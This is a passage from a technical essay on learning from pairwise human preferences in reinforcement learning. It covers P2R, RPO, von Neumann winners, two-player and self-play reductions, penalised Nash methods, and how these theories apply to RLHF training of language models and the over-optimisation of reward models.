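Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Sekhari and colleagues that an algorithm needs on the order of T comparisons to guarantee regret of order √T over T rounds. An algorithm with this guarantee can't, in the worst case, limit its comparisons to a fraction of rounds that shrinks toward zero as T grows.

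This is consistent with P2R's guarantee that the number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Regret of √T means an average loss of ε = 1/√T per round, so T comparisons equal 1/ε² comparisons. P2R's bound also grows at least like 1/ε² when the algorithm's tolerance is proportional to ε. The guarantee holds for a fixed ε, where a slow algorithm and a fast one with the same tolerance need the same number of comparisons.

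For linear rewards, the one-step lower bound of Lee, Yi and Oh implies that on the order of d²/ε² comparisons are needed. RPO's upper bound is larger by a factor of d/α. With ten features, this factor is about 50 if gaps never exceed 1, and about 220,000 if they reach 10. Some of the difference may come from RPO's randomisation, since optimistic methods often save a factor of d but are hard to compute. SE-POPO's result suggests that the exponential factor, 1/α, is also avoidable, at least in one-step problems. Nobody has yet shown which of these factors a practical method can avoid in multi-step problems.

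Lower bounds describe the hardest cases, in which the best options are almost equally good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) analyses one-step problems using the gap between the best response and the others. A larger gap makes the best response easier to identify, and the algorithm can choose not to request a comparison. A robot whose owner clearly prefers one option may therefore need far fewer comparisons than in the worst case.

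### What reuse costs

Wang and colleagues are only partly right that P2R needs many comparisons because of its black-box design. RPO also treats the reward-based algorithm as a black box, and its bound is smaller by a factor of 1/α. RPO also requires less of that algorithm, because it supplies a complete reward function with no errors relative to the task it has set. The algorithm therefore doesn't need a robustness proof or, failing that, the inefficient coin-toss conversion.

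RPO has two other disadvantages compared with P2R. It requires rewards that are linear in known features, whereas P2R works with any reward class of small eluder dimension. It also has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem in every round. For a robot that trains in a fast simulator, 30 extra training runs may cost less than an hour of the owner's time. But a robot that learns in a real kitchen may need weeks for each run, in which case P2R's guarantee of no extra episodes justifies many more comparisons.

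## What if no reward function explains the preferences?

P2R, P-OMLE and RPO all assume that the owner's verdicts come from a hidden reward. Suppose the robot can leave the kitchen in one of three conditions, A, B or C. The owner prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 80% of the time. A reward function would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Changing the link function doesn't help, because every increasing link with σ(0) = 1/2 turns a win rate above one half into a positive reward gap. Such cyclic preferences are called intransitive.

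P2R would still return labels. If the reward class is flexible enough to fit them and the link is logistic, the labels depend on which condition the baseline episode happened to produce:

| Baseline | Label of A | Label of B | Label of C | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.85 | 1.39 | C |
| B | 0.85 | 0 | −0.41 | A |
| C | −1.39 | 0.41 | 0 | B |

So the single episode of random actions at the start determines what the robot learns, and whichever behavior it learns, the owner prefers a different one. Collecting more comparisons doesn't fix this, because it only makes the labels more precise.

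Fitting one Bradley-Terry reward to all the verdicts removes the baseline, but the result then depends on how often each pair is compared. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit puts C 0.41 above A and B. If almost all the comparisons are between B and C, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, it puts B 0.41 above A and C. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2023) describes this dependence in general and proposes learning a preference model instead, which takes two options and predicts the verdict, so it can represent a cycle.

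### The von Neumann winner

Any single condition loses to one of the others, but the robot can randomise. Let it choose A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its win rate then exceeds one half by

- 0.3c − 0.2b against A,
- 0.2a − 0.1c against B,
- 0.1b − 0.3a against C.

Setting all three to zero gives b = 3a and c = 2a. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a = 1/6, b = 1/2 and c = 1/3. The mixture ties with each option:

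| Opponent | Win rate of the mixture |
|---|---|
| A | 1/6 · 50% + 1/2 · 30% + 1/3 · 80% = 50% |
| B | 1/6 · 70% + 1/2 · 50% + 1/3 · 40% = 50% |
| C | 1/6 · 20% + 1/2 · 60% + 1/3 · 50% = 50% |

It also ties with every other mixture, since a mixture's win rate is an average of its options' win rates. This makes it the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the most weight because C beats A by the widest margin.

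In general, let W(π, π′) be the probability that the owner prefers an evening from policy π to one from π′. The von Neumann winner is the policy π that maximises the smallest value of W(π, π′) over all policies π′. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists if policies may randomise. Its worst win rate is exactly one half, because every policy ties with itself.

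An algorithm that learns from finitely many verdicts can only come close. Wang and colleagues measure the error by the duality gap, which for a single policy π equals

2 · max W(π′, π) − 1,

where the maximum is over all opponents π′. A gap of 0.1 means that no policy beats π more than 55% of the time. Always choosing C has a gap of 0.2, because B beats C 60% of the time.

The concept comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In that setting, the options are candidates, and W is the share of voters who prefer one candidate to another. Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) studied it there as a solution that the field calls a maximal lottery, and Dudík and colleagues brought it to dueling bandits in 2015. If one candidate beats every other, the lottery always picks that candidate. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig showed in 2016 that no other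 solution concept satisfies two consistency conditions at once. One is that if two groups of voters agree on a winner, merging the groups doesn't change it. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that this condition is useful when developers want to reuse preference data.

### Do people choose in cycles?

Wang and colleagues say that a single person's preferences can be intransitive, citing experiments the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Munos and colleagues are more cautious and call the question a subject of longstanding research.

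Preferences pooled from several people can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people share the kitchen. One ranks the conditions A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

Pooling can't explain every cycle, though. A person with a fixed ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". In any group of such people, the three percentages therefore add up to at most 200%. In the opening example they add up to 210%, so at least some verdicts there must come from people without a fixed ranking. (This is a calculation, and it assumes that the same people judge all three pairs.)

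Munos and colleagues use a group to show what a reward model can miss. Their population has three types of people, each indifferent between all options except for one firm preference:

| Type | Share | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | B over A |
| 2 | 35% | A over C |
| 3 | 35% | C over B |

The shares are one case of their general formula, with the options renamed. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to these preferences ranks A slightly above the rest, so the reward-maximising policy always picks A. If type 1 grew to slightly more than a third of the population, the policy would switch to always picking B. The von Neumann winner picks A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time, and these probabilities change only gradually as the population's makeup changes. Munos and colleagues consider this better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. This is a judgement about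 fairness, and a household that wants the same routine every evening might disagree.

### Winning often and winning by a lot

The von Neumann winner can differ from the best policy even when a reward function explains the verdicts. In the earlier choice between soaking a dish and scrubbing it, where scrubbing has a 0.61 chance of success, scrubbing wins 50.5% of comparisons under either link, so it is the von Neumann winner. But soaking has the higher expected reward under the logistic link.

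An algorithm that looks for the von Neumann winner needs only win rates, so it avoids the ambiguity of Lemma 2 and doesn't need to know σ. However, its objective differs from expected reward, because win rates measure only how often one policy beats another, while expected reward also depends on by how much.

The hasty policy earned 9 in 60% of its episodes and 0 in the rest. It beat the careful policy about 57% of the time, although its value was 0.6 lower. The difference can be larger in other cases.

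According to Wang and colleagues, the two aims agree if a reward explains the preferences and the transitions are deterministic, because the order of the trajectories is then enough. Swamy and colleagues make the same claim without the condition on transitions, but the scrubbing example shows that the condition is necessary. So someone who believes in a hidden reward and cares about its average has a reason to keep using P2R despite its assumptions.

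### Two copies of the kitchen

In the search for a von Neumann winner, a policy's quality depends on its opponent, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues turn the search into a game between two players, each acting in its own copy of the environment. At the end, the owner compares the two evenings. The first player tries to maximize the probability that the owner prefers the first evening, and the second player tries to minimize it.

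A Nash equilibrium of this game is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Both policies in an equilibrium are von Neumann winners of the original problem (Proposition 11 of the paper). The proof is immediate because the game's payoff is W itself.

This doubled kitchen looks like the one in the failed reduction that Kausik and colleagues analysed. In their setup, a single learner controlled both kitchens and settled on running the careful policy in one and the idle policy in the other. The second player here gains nothing from idling because it is trying to win.

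The players must not see each other's kitchens. A second player who could watch the first kitchen would answer A with C, B with A and C with B, and win at least 60% of the time. The game would then no longer describe the original problem, in which each policy acts without knowing what happens in its opponent's kitchen. This is why Wang and colleagues look for a "restricted" equilibrium, which allows only policies that depend solely on a player's own kitchen.

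### Two learners for final-state preferences

The game becomes easier if the owner judges only how the kitchen looks at the end, which is the example Wang and colleagues give. In this case, their reduction uses two copies of an existing algorithm for adversarial Markov decision processes. In these processes, the transition probabilities stay the same, but an adversary may choose a new reward function for every episode. The algorithm's regret is the total reward the best single policy would have earned over all episodes, minus what the algorithm earned.

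Each round has four steps:

1. Each algorithm proposes a policy and runs it for one episode in its own kitchen.
2. The owner compares the two final states once. The verdict y is 1 if the owner prefers the first kitchen and 0 otherwise.
3. The first algorithm receives the reward y for its last move, and the second receives 1 − y. All earlier moves earn 0.
4. Both algorithms update their policies.

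After K rounds, the method returns a uniform mixture of the first algorithm's K policies. Before each evening, the robot picks one of these policies at random and follows it all evening.

This extends Sparring from bandits to problems with several steps, and like Sparring it needs algorithms whose guarantees cover changing rewards. UCBVI-BF, which P2R could use, has a guarantee only for fixed rewards. The verdict works as an ordinary reward because the opponent's policy is fixed during an episode, so the probability of winning depends only on the robot's last state and move. Tsuchiya and colleagues' warning about independent copies doesn't apply here, because neither player's moves affect the other's kitchen.

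Theorem 12 assumes that each algorithm's regret after K rounds is at most βK^(1−c) with probability at least 1 − δ, for some c between 0 and 1. With K = (4β/ε)^(1/c) rounds, the duality gap of the returned mixture is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The proof requires only the two regret bounds and the fact that every policy ties with itself. We write π̄ for the mixture of the first algorithm's policies, ρ̄ for the mixture of the second's, and v for the first algorithm's average win rate.

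1. By the first regret bound, no fixed policy would have done much better against the same opponents:

v ≥ max W(π, ρ̄) − β/K^c, with the maximum over all π.

2. The second algorithm's average win rate is 1 − v. Its regret bound, rearranged, says

v ≤ min W(π̄, ρ) + β/K^c, with the minimum over all ρ.

3. Together these give

min W(π̄, ρ) ≥ max W(π, ρ̄) − 2β/K^c.

4. The maximum on the right is at least 1/2, because ρ̄ ties with itself. So π̄ wins at least 1/2 − 2β/K^c of the time against every opponent, and no opponent beats it more than 1/2 + 2β/K^c of the time. Its duality gap is therefore at most 4β/K^c, which equals ε for the chosen K.

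The regret bounds compare the algorithm only with memoryless policies, which ignore everything before the current state, while an opponent could use the whole history. This makes no difference here because only the distribution of the final state matters, and for any policy that uses the history, some memoryless policy achieves the same distribution.

For tables, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm whose regret is of order √(S²AH³K). Putting this into the theorem gives about

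S²AH³/ε²

rounds. For the kitchen with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and a gap of 0.1, this is 4 × 10⁹ rounds, each with two episodes and one comparison. P2R with UCBVI-BF had bounds of 4 × 10⁷ episodes and 4 × 10¹⁰ comparisons for the same kitchen. The comparison is rough, because ε measures lost reward for P2R but win rates here. Still, it shows a trade. The two-player method never inverts the link function, so its bound doesn't contain α, but the owner has to judge something in every round.

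Linear models are much more expensive. The 2023 paper uses a subroutine by Sherman and colleagues with regret of order dH²K^(6/7), where d is the number of features. Here c is 1/7, so the theorem raises everything to the seventh power:

d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷.

With ten features, ten steps and a gap of 0.1, that is 10²⁸ rounds. The seventh power comes entirely from the subroutine's regret. A subroutine with regret of order K^(3/4) would give 1/ε⁴, and one with regret of order √K would give 1/ε². The reduction can use any such subroutine that needs no reward information beyond the rewards for the actions it takes. In a linear model, the subroutine can also require rewards that are linear in the features, because Wang and colleagues show that the rewards in step 3 always are.

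In the tabular version, the robot can avoid storing K policies by running the mixture for more episodes, counting how often it takes each action in each state, and using these frequencies as a single policy. This requires no further comparisons. In the paper's lemma, the number of extra episodes is of order SA/ε², but the proof needs H² times as many.

### Preferences over whole evenings

An owner who also cares about noise or wasted water judges more than the final state. The verdict then depends on the whole trajectory and is no longer an ordinary reward for the last move. For this case, Wang and colleagues modify OMLE, the optimistic likelihood method. Their version starts with a class of transition models and a class of preference functions, each of which must contain the true one. A preference function gives the probability that the owner prefers one trajectory to another. In each round,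 the method

1. finds the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate under the most favourable remaining combination of transitions and preferences,
2. finds the opponent that beats this policy most often under the least favourable remaining combination,
3. runs both policies and asks the owner for one verdict,
4. runs further exploration policies to learn about the transitions,
5. removes every model that explains the data much worse than the best-fitting one does.

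The algorithm returns a uniform mixture of the policies from step 1. The true model stays in the set with high probability, so the true win rate of the chosen policy lies between the pessimistic estimate from step 2 and the optimistic one from step 1. If the two estimates are far apart, the remaining models make different predictions about the evenings the robot is about to produce, and the new data will rule some of them out. If the estimates are close, the policy is nearly a von Neumann winner.

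For problems that satisfy OMLE's usual conditions, Theorem 13 leads to a bound of order

(d_P · n · ln M_P + d_W · ln N_W)/ε²,

where M_P and N_W are the numbers of transition models and preference functions, d_P measures the complexity of the transitions, d_W is the eluder dimension of the preference class and n is the number of exploration policies.

This bound also contains no α, but a preference class can be much larger than a reward class. For 100 possible evenings, a table of rewards has 99 independent gaps, whereas a table of preferences has 4,950 independent entries, one for each pair. The formula for the final-state method has no term for this larger size, because the method does not learn the preference function.

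Wang and colleagues describe the method as a direct adaptation of an existing algorithm for games in which players can't observe everything. OMLE normally searches for a policy with a high value, but here it has to search for a policy and its worst opponent, with a set of preference functions in place of the rewards. Changing the rewards given to a finished reward-based program can't produce this behaviour, so the method isn't a black-box reduction.

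### One learner instead of two

The reductions in the 2023 paper need algorithms for either adversarial rewards or games. Wang and colleagues end with the open question of whether an algorithm for a standard single-player problem would be enough.

In 2024, Swamy and colleagues removed one of the two players. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), trains a single learner against its own current policy. Suppose that both players start with the same policy and use the same deterministic algorithm. Because the game is symmetric, both receive the same feedback and make the same update. Their policies therefore stay identical, and there is no need to run the second copy. Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to randomised algorithms.

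There is also a direct proof, similar to that of Theorem 12. A policy that plays against itself wins exactly half the time, so the learner's average win rate is 1/2. If its regret after T rounds is Reg(T), no fixed policy would have won more than 1/2 + Reg(T)/T against the same opponents. Those opponents are the learner's own policies. So no policy beats their mixture more often than that, and the duality gap is at most

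2 · Reg(T)/T,

which is the bound in the paper's Theorem 2.3.

The theorem assumes "full feedback", meaning that the learner is told how every policy would have done against the current one. An appendix covers the more realistic case in which the learner is told the result of only one comparison. The theorem also treats each policy as a separate option, so it gives little information about how much computation is needed. Our kitchen with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, too many to keep a separate weight for each.

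Combining the two papers gives a method for final-state preferences that needs fewer rounds, though this is an inference. In Wang and colleagues' definition, the adversary chooses the rewards after the algorithm has chosen its policy, so the rewards may depend on that policy and one adversarial algorithm is enough. The robot runs its policy in both kitchens and returns only the first episode and its verdict to the algorithm. The gap becomes 2β/K^c instead of 4β/K^c. If regret is of order √K, reaching a given gap takes a quarter as many rounds.

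In practice, SPO samples several trajectories from the current policy, compares each pair, and rewards each trajectory with the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. If five trajectories win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of their four comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated control tasks with simulated preferences. When a single reward function determined the preferences, SPO learned from fewer samples than methods that repeatedly fit a reward model. When some preferences were flipped at random, the two approaches did about equally well. With cyclic preferences from several subpopulations, SPO consistently found the von Neumann winner, while the reward-model method always settled on a deterministic policy. SPO also handled a task in which the agent had to earn as much reward as possible in the first three quarters of an episode without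 exceeding a limit in the last quarter.

This only partly settles the open question. SPO has one player, but its rewards still change whenever its policy changes, so an algorithm designed for a fixed reward has no guarantee. Repeatedly training it to completion against the latest policy doesn't work either. In the opening example, the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so the robot would keep cycling through the three. The equal mixture of the three isn't the von Neumann winner, since C beats it 57% of the time.

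An ordinary algorithm can succeed if each run uses the average of all earlier policies as its opponent. Game theorists call this fictitious play, and a classical result is that the average converges to an equilibrium in finite two-player games of this kind. With final-state preferences, every run is a standard problem with a fixed reward, so an ordinary algorithm can in principle find the von Neumann winner. Applying the classical result here is again an inference. The algorithm needs many separate runs, though, and convergence may be slow. RPO has a similar drawback because it also solves a new problem in every round.

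### Keeping only the last policy

The guarantees so far apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, not to the last one. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) explains that under mirror descent, a standard method for such games, the latest policy can keep circling the equilibrium while the average approaches it. Keeping every policy may be acceptable for a small robot, but it takes a lot of storage if each policy is a large neural network.

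Munos and colleagues make the last policy converge by penalising each player for moving away from a reference policy, as in the penalised objective from the previous section. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this helps because the penalty makes the objective strictly curved in each player's policy, so there is exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. They prove that its last policy approaches the penalised equilibrium at a rate of order 1/T after T updates. Their setting has a single step and a known preference model, so the rate does not show how many human verdicts the algorithm would need.

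The penalised equilibrium isn't the von Neumann winner. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives a formula from which we can calculate the difference. At equilibrium, the probability of each option is proportional to its reference probability times exp(η · w), where w is the option's win rate against the equilibrium policy and η sets how much winning counts relative to the penalty. For the opening example, with a reference policy that picks each option equally often, solving this equation numerically gives:

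| η | A | B | C | Highest win rate of any option against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 36% | 56.4% |
| 10 | 20% | 37% | 44% | 52.2% |
| 100 | 16% | 49% | 35% | 50.3% |
| no penalty | 17% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

With η = 1, the equilibrium has hardly moved from the reference policy, and the most common option is C instead of B.

A weaker penalty brings the solution closer to the von Neumann winner but slows the algorithm down. A penalty of strength α pulls each update towards a fixed policy, the "magnet", and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* proves that the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + α · s per update, where s is the step size. The step size can be at most α/L², where L measures how sharply the game's payoffs change with the policy. If L is 1 and the step size is as large as allowed, reducing the distance a hundredfold takes about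 460 updates when α is 0.1 and about 46,000 when α is 0.01.

Wang, Ma and colleagues therefore keep the penalty but move the magnet. Once the algorithm has nearly solved one penalised game, its solution becomes the magnet for the next. They prove that these solutions get closer and closer to an equilibrium of the original game and converge to it. In the abstract they state a "linear" rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per update, but they prove this rate only within each penalised game, not for the sequence of games.

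*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the last policy produced by a mirror descent method converges at a rate that adapts to the structure of the preferences. If a certain norm of the preference function is below 1, a simpler version converges geometrically. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies mirror descent to image generators that turn noise into a picture over many steps. It makes the simplifying assumption that preferences depend only on the finished picture, not on the steps that produced it.

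These convergence theorems describe how to solve a game whose preferences are already available. Learning the preferences from verdicts costs extra, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives a bound on this cost for one-step problems with the penalty. It covers cyclic preferences as long as a finite class of N preference functions contains the true one. For a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons that guarantees a penalised error of ε is

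8η · (e^(2η) + 4η² · e^(8η)) · C · ln(N/δ)/ε,

where C measures how well the data cover pairs of responses from the reference policy. The growth with 1/ε is an improvement on the 1/ε² that Ye and colleagues had shown in 2024. But with η = 1, C = 1, N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 9.5 million comparisons. The corresponding bound for Bradley-Terry preferences was about 12,000. At η = 10, which in the three-option example still left the policy some way from the von Neumann winner, the factor e^(8η) alone is about 5 × 10³⁴.

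## Does the argument apply to training language models?

Developers of language models were already reusing reward-based algorithms when Wang and colleagues proved their theorem. Lambert describes the recipe that was standard around the release of ChatGPT:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on about 10,000 instructions with good answers.
2. Evaluators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, for about 100,000 prompts, and the developers fit a reward model to the verdicts.
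3. A reward-based algorithm trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the model of step 1.

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. Training minimises the average of

−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where y₁ is the response that the evaluator preferred and σ is the logistic curve. This is the Bradley-Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. If the preferred response scores 1 higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31.

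The algorithm in step 3 is typically a policy-gradient method such as PPO, which researchers also use for games and simulated robots. It receives a numerical reward for each response and never a comparison, so the reward model has the same role as P2R.

Training has since become more complicated. According to Lambert, by 2026 leading models went through many rounds of training with several methods. For tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, the result of the check is the reward, so nobody has to compare answers. Preferences still matter for qualities like style, which are hard to quantify.

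### The pipeline beside P2R

| | P2R | Usual pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| When people compare | During reinforcement learning, if the remaining reward functions disagree about a new trajectory | Before reinforcement learning, or between rounds of it |
| What they compare | The new trajectory with a fixed baseline, m times | Two responses to the same prompt, usually once |
| How it handles uncertainty | It keeps every reward function that fits the labels | It keeps one fitted reward model, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move |
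| What theory guarantees | An ε-optimal policy, if the reward-based algorithm is robust and the other assumptions hold | A near-optimal policy in simplified models, if the data cover good responses |

Neither guarantee extends to the language models that companies train. P2R's guarantee depends on the guarantee of the reinforcement learning algorithm it is used with, and there is no proof that policy-gradient training of a large neural network finds an ε-optimal policy.

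P2R's single baseline must also change to fit this setting. Comparing a poem about autumn with an answer to a tax question makes little sense, so each prompt would need its own baseline response. This change should do no harm, although that is an inference and not part of the theorem. Each label would be too low by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and the policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives, so the shift would change every policy's value equally.

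### The case against fitting the reward first

Wang and colleagues considered fitting a complete reward function before training and rejected it as a general method. Unless someone already has good data, they would first need to find trajectories of good behaviour to include in the comparisons. In an unknown environment this is an exploration problem, which Wang and colleagues argue is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. For example, a kitchen robot that moves at random may never load the dishwasher, and then comparisons of its trajectories can't show how much the owner values a loaded dishwasher. P2R avoids this problem by leaving exploration to the reward-based algorithm and labelling whatever that algorithm finds.

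The objection has less force for language models. A pretrained model already writes sensible answers to most prompts, so its responses are a far better source of comparisons than random actions. But they cover only what the model already does fairly often. Suppose the starting model produces a certain kind of excellent answer once in 100,000 attempts. A dataset with one pair of responses for each of 33,000 prompts then has a 52% chance of containing no answer of that kind.

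Researchers therefore distinguish an offline version of the pipeline, which has only a dataset collected in advance, from an online version, which can request further comparisons as the model changes (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the offline version uses expensive human feedback inefficiently because it can't adapt its exploration. However, an algorithm that still fits the reward separately may fail even if it collects new comparisons.

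### How separate fitting can get stuck

Chen and colleagues, who designed the algorithm for learning from outcomes, constructed a problem in which an algorithm never finds the best policy, even though it refits its reward model after every episode. The algorithm receives the total reward of each episode as feedback, which is more informative than a comparison.

In kitchen terms (the setting is an illustration, but the numbers are theirs), the robot first clears the table and then washes the dishes either in the machine or by hand. The reward class contains the true rewards and one rival:

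| | Clearing | Machine | By hand | Total with machine | Total by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rival | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Using the machine is better by 0.01. Both reward functions give the same total for an evening of washing by hand, so the robot would have to try something else to tell them apart, and a single evening with the machine would be enough.

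After each episode, the algorithm picks the reward function that best fits the totals and uses it to label each step. It then runs one round of GOLF, which drops the Q-functions with large errors and follows the most promising one left. There are four candidates:

| Q-function | Promised total | Method it prefers | Squared error per evening by hand, with the rival's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ (correct) | 0.40 | machine | 0.08 |
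| Q₂ | 0.20 | machine | 0.04 |
| Q₃ | 0.59 | by hand | 0.04 |
| Q₄ | 0.39 | by hand | 0 |

At the start there are no data, so GOLF follows Q₃ and washes by hand. The two reward functions now fit equally well, and the proof assumes that the fit returns the rival. With the rival's labels, Q₃ never has a larger error than Q₁ or Q₂. As long as either of those two remains, Q₃ remains as well, and GOLF follows Q₃ because it promises more. If the errors grow large enough to remove all three, only Q₄ is left, and it also prefers washing by hand. The robot therefore never tries the machine and loses 0.01 every evening, for ever. (Chen and colleagues print different errors for Q₂, apparently by mistake, but their conclusion holds.)

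The example depends on the assumption about ties because GOLF, as defined in the proof, applies the latest fit to all past data. If the fit returned the true rewards even once after enough evenings, Q₁ would have no error, Q₃ would drop out, and the robot would try the machine. The example shows only that separate fitting can fail in the worst case.

GOLF fails because it treats the fitted rewards as correct. The rival predicts every total correctly but is off by 0.20 on each step, and GOLF cannot detect this error.

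Chen and colleagues' own algorithm avoids this by choosing the Q-function and the reward function jointly. Its rule soon rejects Q₃ on evenings by hand, because Q₃ has an error of 0.04 per evening with either reward function. Two pairs have no error, Q₁ with the true rewards, which predicts 0.40, and Q₄ with the rival rewards, which predicts 0.39. The algorithm picks the pair with the higher prediction, uses the machine, and observes a total that is inconsistent with the rival reward function.

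P2R avoids the trap in a different way. Suppose the owner compares single moves and the baseline is clearing the table. Washing by hand is then worse than the baseline by 0.01 under the true rewards and better by 0.39 under the rival. Because the two functions disagree, P2R queries the owner, and the answer rules out the rival on the first evening. If the owner compares whole evenings instead, P2R may not need to query the owner about washing by hand, but it also doesn't split the total into steps, and the reward-based algorithm gets a correct label for the evening. To guarantee a loss below 0.01, that algorithm has to try the machine at some point. P2R then queries the owner about that evening if the two functions differ by more than the tolerance allows.

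Language-model training usually has one reward for the whole response, so it can't mislabel steps in this way. But a simpler version of the trap remains, because a model that always gives the response with the highest fitted reward may never produce a better response whose fitted reward is too low. The KL penalty reduces this risk, as it does for greedy sampling, because the policy can still give any response that the starting model could.

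### Do the theorem's assumptions hold?

P2R's main advantage, that it adds no episodes, matters less for a language model than for a robot. When the model adds a word to its response, the next state is the text so far plus that word, so the transitions are known and deterministic. Lambert notes that implementations usually treat the whole response as one action. An episode takes some computing time, but it isn't needed to learn how the environment works. The exceptions are conversations with several turns, where the user's next message is uncertain, and tasks in which the model operates other software.

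If chance plays no role, the order of the responses to a prompt is enough to find the best one. The link function still matters under a KL penalty, because the penalised objective trades reward against distance from the starting model, so the size of the reward gaps affects the result. Assuming a link that doubles every reward gap has the same effect as halving the penalty.

The usual data also lack the repeated verdicts that P2R needs for each label. The pipeline doesn't need them because it fits all the verdicts at once, so comparisons on similar prompts inform the same estimates. P-OMLE also pools its evidence, which makes it theoretically closer to the pipeline than P2R is.

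A harder problem is deciding when to ask, since P2R's exact test for disagreement may be too hard to compute for a large neural network. A common substitute is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can mislead, because verdicts don't determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt. If one model scores two responses 5 and 4 and another scores them 2 and 1, their scores for each response differ by 3, although both models prefer the first response by 1 point. P2R avoids this problem because it uses only the gap to the baseline.

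The assumption about the size of the errors fails most seriously. Theorem 4 requires every label to be accurate to within g(ε), including the labels of unusual trajectories. A fitted reward model may be accurate on average for the responses in its training data, but training moves the policy towards responses that score highly, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Lambert calls the result over-optimisation and attributes it to the reward being at best a proxy for the real aim.

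A small calculation shows how little error is needed. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about 99.9% of the starting model's responses, which are all equally good, and overrates the remaining 0.1% by 5. The average error is only 0.005, and a test on a few hundred responses would probably miss it. With a KL penalty of strength 1/η, the best policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η · r) and rescales. The overrated responses then make up the following share:

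| η | Share of overrated responses |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 0.1% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 96% |

A weaker penalty therefore makes a rare error the policy's usual behaviour. A fixed reward model gives an overrated response the same wrong score every time, whereas P2R could detect the error when the policy first produced the response.

Real reward models make errors that training could exploit. Xu and colleagues cite results on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content without being biased by style. A leading reward model with 8 billion parameters ranked 46.6% of the pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before judging, reached 78.9%, but such judges are much slower.

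### Asking only where the reward model is uncertain

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested the idea behind P2R, that expensive verdicts should go to cases the reward model can't settle. None implements P2R. They don't use a fixed baseline trajectory, m repetitions or the set of all reward functions that fit the data, so their results don't test Theorem 4.

Xu and colleagues' method is the closest in structure. Their reward model takes two responses together and estimates the gap between them, which removes the problem of the unknown level. It also estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. During reinforcement learning, the system generates a group of responses to each prompt and computes how each compares with the others on average. If a pair is close enough to the training data, the system uses the reward model's estimate. Otherwise it sends the pair to a strong language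 model to judge.

A verdict can be unpredictable because the responses are almost equally good or because they are unlike the reward model's training data, and this measure of uncertainty separates the two cases. More information helps only in the second case, so only distance from the training data triggers a call to the judge. P2R makes the same distinction. It doesn't query the owner if all the remaining functions put the gap near zero, even though the owner's verdict would be close to random.

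The reward model was less accurate on pairs that it marked as uncertain. To test whether choosing pairs by uncertainty mattered, Xu and colleagues also sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. Choosing by uncertainty gave more accurate preferences and better results after training. The experiment differs from P2R in two ways that limit the conclusions we can draw. The judge was a machine, not a person, and its verdicts were used to train the policy but not to improve the reward model. Similar uncertain pairs therefore have to be sent to the judge each time they appear, so the number of calls can grow with the length of training, which P2R was designed to prevent.

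Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) instead used each verdict to improve the reward model. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on up to 200,000 prompts, each with one comparison. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the responses, and they fitted the reward model before training the policy. The new method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. It also chose which responses to compare based on its uncertainty about the reward, which it estimated with several output layers on one network.

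The new method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to perform as well as the offline version did with 200,000. Performance is how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. The paper's larger claim, that a million comparisons would match a billion, is an extrapolation.

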